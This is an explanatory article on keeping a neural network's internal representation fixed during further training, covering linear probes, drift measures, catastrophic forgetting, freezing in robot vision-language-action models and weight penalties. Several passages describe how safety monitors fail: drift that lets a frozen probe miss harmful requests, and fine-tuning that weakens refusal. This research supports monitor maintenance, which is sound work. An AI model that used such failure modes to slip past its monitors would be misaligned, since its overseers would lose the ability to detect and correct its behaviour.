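# Keeping one internal representation fixed while a neural network keeps learning

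## What it means to keep one representation fixed

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The calculation runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 32 layers, each layer produces 4,096 activations for every token (a word or piece of a word).

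Keeping a representation fixed means holding one chosen pattern of a network's internal activations in place, such as a direction or a layer's output, while the rest of the network keeps learning. Activations contain some of what the network has computed about its input, and a monitoring tool or a later part of the same network can come to rely on that information. Further training would otherwise change the activations.

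### Directions and readouts

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. In the classic example, retold in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the step from the point for "king" to the point for "queen" is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The survey also lists directions for the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a place, along with cases that don't fit, such as some models' arrangement of the days of the week on a circle. How well a direction captures a concept can depend a lot on how one defines the concept. Linear classifiers applied to a small network trained on games of Othello could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but "my" stones from "your" stones 99% of the time.

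A readout is a fixed function that turns the representation into a number or a label. Usually it is a dot product with one vector. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write the picture out like this. If $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in input $x$, and $\phi_i$ is the vector along which the layer encodes it, then

$$a(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i,\qquad r_i\cdot a(x)\approx f_i(x),$$

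where $a(x)$ is the layer's activation and $r_i$ is the readout vector. They use $r_i$ to model how later layers get at a feature, but a tool bolted on from outside works the same way. The usual tool is a linear probe: record the activations for a few hundred labelled inputs, fit a linear classifier to them, and keep the classifier.

The most common reason to keep a representation fixed is to keep low-compute monitors working. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) describes linear probes that screen prompts for safety violations and injected instructions before a model starts to answer. Upgrading the model typically means collecting new labels and retraining the probe, which the paper looks for ways to avoid. Safety behaviors can also depend on a representation, as a chat model's refusals do. Some proposals would also tie an agent's goal to a concept inside the agent, so a change in the concept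 would change the goal.

### Forgetting, and its opposite

When neural networks train on something new, they by default quickly lose most of what they learned before, according to Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on five classes of pictures and then on five others. Under plain training, its accuracy on the first five fell from 93.3% to 66.9%, while it reached 96.4% on the new ones.

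A network can always avoid forgetting by not learning anything new. The difficulty is preventing forgetting while preserving plasticity, the network's ability to learn new things, because the two goals conflict. Si and Qin (2026) measured this conflict directly in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*. They added a penalty for changing the activations that a network had produced on its first task. As they increased the penalty, those activations changed less and the network learned later tasks less well. They note that a better-designed penalty might interfere less with later learning.

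### A network with two weights

A single unit is enough to show the difficulty. It computes w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights w = (1,1). The concept readout uses the unit's value on a stored example p = (1,1), which is 2. Examples used to measure or protect the representation, like p, are called probe inputs. A new task then requires the value 3 on the input q = (1,0), where the unit currently gives 1.

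Ordinary training reduces the squared error ½(w·q − 3)², whose gradient is (w·q − 3)q, a multiple of q. The second entry of q is zero, so only the first weight changes, until w = (3,1). The error on the new task is then zero, but the reading on p has risen from 2 to 4, even though the readout is unchanged and p never appeared in the new training data.

What carried the damage across is the overlap between the two inputs. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, derive this for a network in which only the last layer of weights learns. A training step on new data changes the output on an old input $x$ by

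$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ the new task's loss, $x'$ runs over the new examples and the $g_\mu$ are the features feeding the last layer. In the two-weight unit the features are just the inputs, so Θ(p,q) = p·q = 1. That equals q·q, and so every unit gained on q adds a unit on p. Had the probe input been (0,1), the overlap would have been zero and its reading would have stayed put.

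In this model, forgetting requires overlap, but overlap alone does not cause it. If the new task requires the same answers on the same inputs, more training does no harm. Consistent with this, Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting in image classifiers was worst when the old and new tasks were moderately similar.

### Four things "fixed" can mean

Keeping a representation fixed could mean that the weights do not change, or that the activations on the probe inputs do not change. It could also mean only that the old readout still gives right answers, or that the rest of the network still uses the representation as it did before. People shift between these senses, and a representation can be fixed in one sense but not in another.

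If a network's weights don't change, the same input gives the same activations (apart from any deliberate randomness), but a readout of those activations can still be wrong on a new kind of input. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" readout to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 on yes/no questions, without training the model itself. They then replayed a prewritten conversation in which the model discusses its own consciousness. By the end, on questions about that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the readout scored factual answers as non-factual and the reverse. Its scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. One can argue that the readout only ever tracked what is true for the role the model is playing, but that would be little better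 for anyone relying on it to measure factuality.

Even if the activations on the stored probe inputs stay exactly the same, the weights can change a lot, and so can the activations on other inputs. In the small example, setting w = (0,2) changes both weights but still gives 2 on p, while the value on q drops from 1 to 0.

The old readout can keep working even when the activations move considerably. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each. Further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. A probe's score is based on a dot product with a fixed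 vector, so movement at right angles to that vector doesn't change it. If rotation were the only change, and the two classes formed round clouds, a probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the available separation, where θ is the rotation angle. For the four distilled models, that fraction is 82–86%. The probes kept 88–98%, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect their scores.

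*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from a larger study. It covers 138 versions of eight chat models, each trained further on harmless data such as general instructions or math problems. Many of these versions became more likely to help with harmful requests. In those versions, the activation at the end of a request moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The old probe, applied to the activation at that point, still separated the two classes as well as before in all 138 versions (AUC at least 0.9987). It did less well on requests from sources not in its training data, where it kept a median of 0.84 of its original separation in the versions with weakened refusal.

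But one of those versions complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The old readout was still correct, but the model's behavior no longer followed it. The representation therefore passes the old-readout test, even though the network seems to use it differently. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the mere presence of information in a network must be interpreted with care. Testing whether the network uses that information requires an intervention. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) intervenes in image models that count objects by swapping in activations from another picture and checking whether the answer changes. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations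 did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the swap flipped the answer even though probes could recover little of the count there. Another method, amnesic probing, deletes the information that a probe reads and tests what the network can still do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits it to Elazar and colleagues, who found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the task.

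In the reverse case, the network can still use the representation, but an outside probe can no longer read it. This is the more troublesome case for a monitor, because no test of behavior would reveal it. Suppose we shuffle the units of a layer and shuffle the next layer's incoming weights to match. The network's outputs stay exactly the same, but a probe that expects the old order now gives meaningless readings. Real training has a similar but milder effect. Si and Qin trained a recurrent network on 18 tasks in a row, mixing stored examples of the earlier tasks into each new one (a method called replay). Accuracy on old tasks stayed at 0.95 or above almost throughout, while the similarity between a trial's early and late activity fell to 0.59 at the widest gap.

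The right sense therefore depends on what the representation is used for. A monitor requires the old readout to keep working, while a safety behavior requires the rest of the network to keep using the representation. A goal tied to a concept requires both, including on inputs that may be unlike any in the probe set.

### Measuring drift

Drift is the change in the representation of the same inputs between two points in training. The simplest measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the old and the new activation vector:

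$$\cos(a,a')=\frac{a\cdot a'}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'\rVert}.$$

Si and Qin average this cosine over the probe inputs and report one minus the average as the drift. This number is easy to compute, but it is also easy to mistake for a measure of how much the reading has changed. Suppose the readout vector is (1,0). If an activation moves from (1,0) to (1,1), the cosine is 0.71 and the drift is 0.29, but the reading stays the same. If the activation moves to (3,0) instead, the drift is zero, but the reading triples.

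Another family of measures compares whole patterns of activation. The common one is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the old activations in a matrix $X$ and the new ones in $Y$, with one row per probe input and each column shifted to have mean zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. (Ramasesh and colleagues print the two lower norms squared, which must be a slip, since a representation would then not score 1 against itself.) With this measure Ramasesh and colleagues showed that layers near the input barely change when a classifier learns a second task, and layers near the output change a lot. CKA deliberately ignores rotations, reshufflings and overall rescaling. For comparing two networks that is a virtue. For protecting a fixed readout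 it is close to disqualifying, because the shuffled layer above would score a perfect 1.

The most direct measure of the problem is the old readout's accuracy, compared with that of a readout refitted to the new activations. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) argue for using the refitted readout to measure real loss, because shuffling the features that enter a classifier's final layer makes its accuracy collapse without removing any information. Ramasesh and colleagues had already run a similar comparison on three image classifiers. Their refitted readout used activations from the whole network rather than from one layer, so they ran the same fit on an untrained network as a control.

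| Network | First-task accuracy before second task | After second task, old readout | After second task, refitted readout | Same fit, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% | 44.7% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

Most of the apparent loss is a mismatch between the readout and activations that still hold the information. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment and separate it from a loss of capacity, which no linear refit at that layer can undo. A feature's capacity is

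$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}.$$

It equals 1 when the feature's vector is at right angles to all the others. For two vectors of equal length, it falls to 0.67 if training turns one until it is 45° from the other, because any reading of one then includes part of the other.

Both kinds of damage can occur together. Cao and colleagues read their models at the end of the request and also at the last token before the answer begins. At that last token, in the versions with weakened refusal, the old probe kept a median of 0.38 of its original separation between harmful and harmless requests, and a refitted probe kept 0.67. Refitting thus recovered a little under half of the lost separation. The old probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, but at its original threshold it missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests. A measure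 based on ranking, such as AUC, would not show these misses, which matter in deployment because a monitor there uses a threshold.

High accuracy after refitting a readout shows that a repair is possible, given labelled examples and a chance to use them. That is little help when the readout has to stay as it is. In that case, the old readout's accuracy is what matters, and it needs checking during training as well as after. Hess and colleagues trained a network on five tasks in turn, each time including all the earlier data. Even with this full replay, accuracy on the first task dropped sharply at the start of each new task before recovering, so anything reading the network during the drop would get a degraded version.

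### Why a fixed readout protects nothing

Freezing a probe's weights fixes only the readout, which is the last step. The representation the probe reads depends on all the upstream weights, meaning every weight that helps compute it from the input, and training can change any of them. This is why the reading doubled in the two-weight unit even though the readout never changed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that as representations drift, a frozen probe's score can fall while the behavior it was supposed to catch continues.

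A deep network has many upstream weights. For example, someone might read a concept after layer 20 of a 32-layer transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a running sum for each token, and every layer adds its output to that sum. After layer 20, the sum contains the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of 20 layers, each computed from what the layers below had added. Masip and colleagues conjecture that small changes compound from layer to layer, since keeping a feature's direction requires all those layers to stay consistent with one another.

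The blunt remedy is to freeze the initial encoding and layers 1 to 20. This keeps the activations after layer 20 unchanged on every possible input and leaves 12 of the 32 layers trainable. Fewer layers remain trainable when the concept is deeper in the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tsatsos found that the best layer for a harmfulness probe ranged from the 13th to the 24th, depending on which prompts were in the training set, so freezing every layer up to the best one would leave between 8 and 19 trainable.

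Even this remedy does not cover the last of the four senses, because layers 21 to 32 can stop using the concept entirely while the probe still detects it perfectly. The remedy also restricts later learning, since the network must build anything new from what the first 20 layers already compute.

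## Freezing a pretrained model inside a robot policy

Freezing all the upstream weights of the two-weight unit keeps w at (1,1), so the reading on p stays at 2. But the value on q also stays at 1 when the new task requires 3, so the error stays at ½(1 − 3)² = 2 and the unit cannot learn the task. Freezing only one of the weights does no better. If only the second weight is frozen, the reading on p still rises to 4, because the gradient changes only the first. Freezing the first weight instead prevents the unit from learning the new task at all.

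Freezing a unit can be harmless if something downstream can still learn. Suppose we add a new output that multiplies the frozen unit's value by a trainable number c. Training moves c from 1 to 3, so the new output on q becomes 3, while the old readout still gives 2 on p. Now suppose the task also requires an output of 0 on the input (0,1). The frozen unit gives 1 on both (0,1) and (1,0), so no function of its value can tell them apart. Freezing therefore does little harm when the new skill can be built from distinctions that the frozen part already makes, but it is a serious limitation when the frozen part discards something the skill requires. It is hard to work out in advance which case applies to a large model, and some of the clearest experiments come from robotics.

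### Adding robot actions to a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. Robotics researchers often train one further to control a robot, because it has already learned from web data what a spoon looks like and what "put it in the bin" means. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied how this further training affects the original knowledge. Their pretrained part, the backbone, is PaliGemma, whose language model has 2 billion weights. They attach an "action expert" to it, a smaller transformer whose 300 million weights start out random. In its own account of the work, *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence compares such a module to a motor cortex added to a visual and a prefrontal cortex.

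The action expert outputs the robot's next 50 actions as one chunk of continuous numbers. It learns by a method called flow matching. Take a real chunk $a$ from a demonstration, mix it with random noise $\omega$ in some proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and train the expert $f$ to predict the difference between the noise and the real chunk:

$$a^{\tau}=\tau a+(1-\tau)\,\omega,\qquad L_{\text{flow}}=\lVert \omega-a-f(a^{\tau})\rVert^2 .$$

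At run time the expert starts from pure noise and quickly removes it in a few steps. The company's earlier model π0, which has such an expert, can issue commands 10 times a second, compared with about 1.3 for a model that writes out its actions token by token.

The expert gets information about the scene and the instruction from the backbone through attention. Attention is the part of a transformer layer in which one token's calculation draws on other tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value the first token receives. The backbone's weights produce the keys and values that the expert uses, so the gradient of the expert's error passes back through those keys and values and changes the backbone's weights. Early in training, that gradient comes from an expert that has not learned anything yet.

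Driess and colleagues find that this harms the robot's ability to follow instructions. When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 ignored the command and picked up a piece of trash. They presume that gradient interference is the cause, and one of their comparison models provides some indirect support. It generates continuous actions with the backbone's own weights, so only a small input and output layer starts out random, and it followed language better than π0.

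### Freezing the backbone

If the new module's gradients do the damage, the obvious remedy is to freeze the backbone and train only the new module. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, notes that freezing the backbone also greatly reduces memory use and training time, enough to make training feasible on consumer graphics cards.

Driess and colleagues froze the backbone, and the robot scored 0% on shirt folding. It also did badly at putting household items in a drawer. They argue that vision-language models see no robot data in pretraining, so their representations are not sufficient for control. This looks like the case from the toy example where freezing hurts performance. The experiment does not show whether the backbone lacks the information, such as the exact position of a sleeve, or contains it in a form that the expert could not learn to use.

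There is some evidence for the second possibility. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) adds trainable tokens to the backbone's input sequence, and these take part in attention in the layers they pass through. This design still works with the backbone frozen, while OpenVLA-OFT, which has no such tokens, does not. So how a new module accesses frozen features matters, as well as what the features contain. *Actions as Language* (2025) instead changes the task to suit the features. It rewrites robot actions as descriptions in ordinary words, which brings the robot data closer to the backbone's pretraining data and reduces the need to retrain the whole backbone.

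### Stopping one gradient

Driess and colleagues leave the backbone trainable but prevent the expert's error from updating it. Their method, knowledge insulation, has three parts.

The backbone itself learns to predict robot actions as text-like tokens. A tokenizer called FAST compresses each chunk of actions with a cosine transform, similar to the compression in image files, and turns the result into discrete tokens. The backbone learns to predict these the same way it learned to predict words. This training is meant to push the backbone toward representations that are useful for control, and the robot never uses the tokens when it runs.

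They also keep training the backbone on general data, such as image captions, questions about pictures and locating objects, so that it loses less of what it knew. The combined loss is

$$L=-\sum_j M_j\log p_\theta(y_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j})+\alpha\,M^{\text{act}}L_{\text{flow}},$$

where the first term covers both words and action tokens, $M_j$ and $M^{\text{act}}$ switch the terms on or off for each example, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the flow term.

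The third part is a stop-gradient, written sg. *FineART* (2026), which describes a two-armed robot model that uses the same method, defines it neatly: sg(x) = x when the network computes its output, but the derivative of sg(x) is zero when it learns. Let the subscript $b$ stand for backbone tokens and $a$ for action-expert tokens. The attention output for the expert's tokens is then

$$E_a=P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b)+P_{aa}V_a,\qquad (P_{ab},P_{aa})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top},\;Q_aK_a^{\top}\big),$$

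where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values and $P$ holds the attention weights. The expert gets exactly the same numbers from the backbone as before. Its error can still change $Q_a$, $K_a$ and $V_a$, but the path into $K_b$ and $V_b$ is closed. Since the two losses now train separate sets of weights, α can simply be 1. An attention mask also keeps the expert from looking at the FAST tokens, which would otherwise give it the answer.

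Driess and colleagues write that stopping the gradient makes sense "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions directly. Without action tokens to predict, the backbone would get no training signal from robot control and would be much like a frozen one.

### How well insulation works

The evaluation used ten trials per task on real robots. The insulated model had the best results on each of these tasks, including the drawer task in a room that was not in its training data. The baselines often failed to open the drawer. On clearing a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. π0-FAST, which writes out action tokens and has no expert, learned as quickly as the insulated model and followed instructions well, but took twice as long to clear the table. Training on both kinds of action adds about 20% to the computation, but the faster learning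 saves more than that.

The gap is much smaller on two standard benchmarks, LIBERO and DROID. LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks, scored here by success rate, and DROID is a set of real tabletop tasks, scored by average progress.

| Model | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 0.55 ± 0.09 |
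| π0 | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 0.49 ± 0.09 |
| π0-FAST | 96.4% | 96.8% | 88.6% | 60.2% | 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | – |

The insulated model and π0 score within about a point of each other on LIBERO, and their error margins on DROID overlap. The evidence for insulation therefore comes mostly from the paper's own real-world tasks and from training speed.

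In knowledge insulation, the benefit of stopping the gradient for language following also depends on the training data. Stopping the gradient improved language following compared with π0 and with a version trained on both kinds of action without the stop-gradient. But with the general image-and-text data added, the version without the stop-gradient followed instructions well too, so the two measures seem to be partial substitutes. The general data mattered particularly for objects that the robot had never handled.

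Other groups have since adopted the method. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes its use in π0.6, a later model in the same line. *LabVLA* (2026), which presents a model for laboratory robots, reports that letting the flow loss into the backbone made its representations less reliable for the action module. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) gives weaker support for the method. In its driving experiments, blocking the expert's gradient made predictions substantially worse when the backbone did not also learn from action tokens, as the "if and only if" would lead one to expect. When the backbone did learn from them, blocking the gradient made little difference to driving error, which suggests that insulation should not be the default everywhere.

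### Shielded is not the same as fixed

Knowledge insulation stops the expert's error from changing the backbone, but every backbone weight remains trainable, and the action tokens carry much the same information about robot control as that error would have. In the two-weight unit, this would be like blocking one loss with a target of 3 on q while a second loss has the same target. The weights would still end at (3,1), and the reading on p would still be 4.

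So the method doesn't guarantee that the activations on any probe input stay the same, or that an old readout keeps working. Driess and colleagues tested the robot's behavior, which is the right test for their purpose. Someone who had fitted a monitor to PaliGemma's activations before the robot training would have to recheck it afterward.

If an exact copy of the old representation is essential, a robot policy can keep a frozen encoder alongside a trainable one. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier robot models that do this with two vision encoders (the parts that turn an image into activations), which doubles the memory and computation. A readout on the frozen encoder never changes, but the rest of the network may not use that encoder. The design therefore suits a monitor of what the camera sees better than a safety behavior.

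### Freezing vision and freezing language

Huang and colleagues also tested which parts of a robot model can be frozen. Their models have two vision encoders, DINOv2, which is good at shape and depth, and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text. A language model takes both encoders' output. They froze different parts, trained the rest on robot demonstrations and measured success rates on two simulated benchmarks.

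| Frozen part | SimplerEnv, trained tasks | SimplerEnv, new conditions | LIBERO-90, trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83% |
| Both vision encoders | 20.0% | 15.0% | 92% |
| DINOv2 only | 30.5% | 33.6% | 89% |
| SigLIP only | 31.0% | 29.7% | 73% |
| Early language layers | 0.0% | 2.2% | 91% |
| Whole language model | 0.0% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Everything pretrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19% |

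Freezing the language model severely hurt performance, while freezing the vision encoder usually improved it. Freezing vision likely helps because robot datasets are small and narrow, so an encoder trained on them overfits. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the depth maps recovered from a fine-tuned DINOv2 had degraded into nearly uniform blurs. The language layers, by contrast, have to learn something new because they turn the scene and instruction into features for the action module.

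There are exceptions. Freezing SigLIP alone hurt performance on LIBERO-90. Freezing the early language layers helped on one benchmark and reduced success to zero on the other. In the LIBERO runs, which used the VLA-Adapter design, success fell from 83% to 19% with a frozen backbone, so the design's trainable tokens evidently do not prevent such losses in every setting.

The MAPS paper concludes that freezing is too blunt and proposes pulling each layer back toward its original weights. The pull is strongest in the first vision layers and falls steadily to zero by the last language layer. On SimplerEnv, MAPS reached 30.0% on trained tasks and 35.8% under new conditions, far better than ordinary fine-tuning but hardly better than freezing DINOv2 alone. On a real robot arm, where ordinary fine-tuning was the only comparison, MAPS raised average success from 40% to 72.5% on trained tasks and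 from 22.5% to 52.5% on altered ones. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) also seeks a compromise, freezing only part of the vision encoder.

### Which parts of a language model to freeze

In language models the choice is usually between attention and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-weight model Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. After ordinary training it had learned 94.6% of the new facts, but its accuracy on the test facts was 78.0%, about 15 points below its peak. When they froze everything except attention, accuracy on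 the test facts was 93.1%, but the model learned only 1.0% of the new facts.

This is the two-weight result again, but here it can be useful, since someone who wants a model to learn a format or a manner of answering may be glad that it learns no new facts. When the test was repeated with Alpaca, a set of instructions for training assistants, attention-only training limited the loss on old facts to 0.9 points, against 7.4 for ordinary training. The share of answers that a judge model preferred rose from 38.8% to 47.2% with attention-only training, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training.

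Self-distillation is a rival to freezing for anyone who wants the new facts as well. Kaplan and colleagues train the model briefly on known facts, keep a frozen copy as a "teacher", and then train on everything with an added penalty:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{model}}\big).$$

KL measures how far the model's predicted probabilities for the next token have moved from the teacher's. All the weights can change, as long as the outputs stay similar. The model lost 2 points on old facts, down from about 15, and its score on new facts was within 1.5 points of ordinary training. On Alpaca, answers from self-distillation were preferred slightly more often than those from ordinary training (52.3%), and the model lost 1.7 points on old facts.

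A separate experiment trained the model on made-up facts about places and measured how far its layer 14 activations for real places drifted, again using cosine similarity. Drift rose to about 5% in the first epoch under every method. It then rose to about 11% under ordinary training but stayed near 5% under self-distillation. The self-distillation penalty, which applies to outputs, therefore also limited drift in an internal layer, but did not keep that layer fixed.

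The same experiment shows that protection is hardly needed when the new names' activations overlap little with those of familiar names. Facts about half-familiar place names such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena) caused a lot of forgetting, while facts about random identifiers caused very little, even when there were a million of them. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting rose steadily with the average cosine similarity between the new names' activations and those of real cities, from 2.1 points at a similarity of 0.45 to 3.8 at 0.58, 7.2 at 0.64 and 10.3 at 0.71. This is the same overlap effect as in the two-weight unit, but in a real language model. Kaplan and colleagues derive that learning a new fact shifts the score of an answer to an old question in proportion to $k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}$, where each $k$ is the activation vector for the subject of the fact.

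Parts of the attention mechanism behave differently from one another. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate the query and key weights, which determine how much each token attends to others, from the value and output weights, which determine what information it receives from them. They trained one group at a time in a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, freezing the others. The model learned to predict the output of short programs in one experiment and memorized new facts in another.

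| Weights trained | Program outputs correct | Old facts kept after learning programs | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 29.4% | 67.2% | 1.0% |
| Value and output | 29.2% | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| Feed-forward | 21.1% | 6.8% | 92.2% |

Training everything kept only 4.6% of the old facts. Training just the queries and keys gave the best result for this new skill, both in learning it and in preserving old facts, but it is a poor choice for learning new facts. It reached the same accuracy on programs as value-output training while preserving twice as much, so how well a module learns a new skill doesn't predict how much its training harms what the model already knew.

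Peng and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing storage from access. In a small transformer that had memorized random sequences, they reset one group of weights and retrained the whole model on a tenth of the sequences. After they reset the feed-forward layers, the model recovered essentially none of the other sequences, provided those layers had been large enough to store them all. After they reset the value and output weights, it recovered 35% of the information in the lightest test. The sequences were still stored, but the network had lost access to them. This resembles the misaligned readouts described earlier, but occurs inside the network. Repairing it also takes little old data. Mixing 1% of the old sequences into later training raised the amount that value-output training preserved from 19% to 76%.

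### Frozen weights with changing inputs

Freezing selected modules has the same problem as freezing only a readout, because the layers below can still change. Suppose the two-weight unit stays frozen at (1,1), but a trainable number g, initially 1, multiplies the first input before it reaches the unit. Training the network to output 3 on q moves g to 3, and the reading on p becomes 3 + 1 = 4, which is the same damage as before.

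Aguilar (2026) states in *What Should We Freeze?* that the frozen part keeps computing the same thing only if no path leads into it from any trainable weight. Freezing everything up to layer 20, as in the last section, satisfies this condition. Aguilar's alternative is to freeze a chosen set of units throughout the network and cut all connections into them from trainable units. The connections in the other direction stay, so trainable units can still use the frozen ones. Cutting connections changes the frozen units' activations at the start, but training does not change them further.

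Aguilar tested this on an image classifier that had learned 20 classes of pictures and then had to learn to read digits. With 70% of the units frozen and the connections cut, the network kept 57.3% accuracy on the old classes and reached about 81% on the digits. Fine-tuning the whole network at a much lower learning rate kept 32.6% on the old classes. To choose which units to freeze, he multiplied the size of each unit's outgoing weights by its typical activity. This method beat random selection by a wide margin when he cut the connections, but did worse than random when he left them in place and froze the same 70%.

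Transformers don't allow clean cuts, because all their layers share one running sum. There Aguilar freezes all the attention weights and then the feed-forward weights whose changes would disturb the output most. For weight $(i,j)$ the score is

$$\pi_{ij}=r_i^2\;\mathbb{E}[x_j^2],$$

where $x_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies and $r_i$ is how strongly a change in output $i$ carries forward. A version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights learned 150 invented facts under this scheme, at a learning rate chosen to cause damage. Aguilar measured what it kept by its worst score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. The original model scored 57.7%. Full fine-tuning reduced that to 26.3%, freezing attention alone gave 35.6%, and also freezing a random 35% of the feed-forward weights gave 42.6%. Choosing the same number by score gave 50.2%. Recall of the new facts was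 around 99% throughout. A better choice of weights thus costs almost nothing in learning here, but even the best choice lost 7 points, because the frozen weights' inputs still moved.

Aguilar freezes attention, while Kaplan and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers. These choices are compatible because Aguilar's models had to learn new facts, whereas the models Kaplan and colleagues trained did best on old facts when they learned no new ones.

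### Freezing too early

Timing also matters. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a four-layer transformer with 2 million weights on a puzzle in which potions change the properties of stones. The model had to work out the effect of a potion it had not seen used. It first learned to answer with one of the eight stones in the current puzzle, and only much later to pick the right one.

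Saha and colleagues then repeated the training many times, each time freezing one layer at a different point. Freezing a transformer layer soon after the first stage delayed the later stages substantially, and sometimes the model had still not reached them after 1,000 passes through the data. Freezing the layer later shortened the delay and eventually eliminated it. Freezing the initial encoding of the tokens had much less effect. They use the term "plasticity window" for the period in which a layer still has to change.

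This was a tiny model trained on a single puzzle, so we can infer little about large models from the length of these windows. But the result shows that a layer can already support one correct ability while later abilities still require it to change. Freezing a concept's upstream weights as soon as the concept appears could therefore block those later abilities. The failure at shirt folding may be an example, since PaliGemma was frozen before it had learned anything about robots. One could test this by freezing the backbone partway through robot training, after the action tokens have had some effect on it, though the representation one wanted to keep might have drifted by then.

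## Penalizing changes to important weights, from Atari games onward

Freezing leaves each weight either fully trainable or not trainable at all, and a penalty allows everything in between. All the weights keep learning, but the loss grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for weights that matter more to what the network already does. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). After training on an old task A, the network learns a new task B by minimizing

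$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task A, $F_i$ is its importance to that task and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. Each term acts like a spring that pulls one weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect a good solution for B to exist near the old weights, because in a large network many different settings of the weights perform equally well.

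### Deriving the penalty

The formula comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. By Bayes' rule, if the data consist of an old part $D_A$ and an independent new part $D_B$, then

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)+\text{constant}.$$

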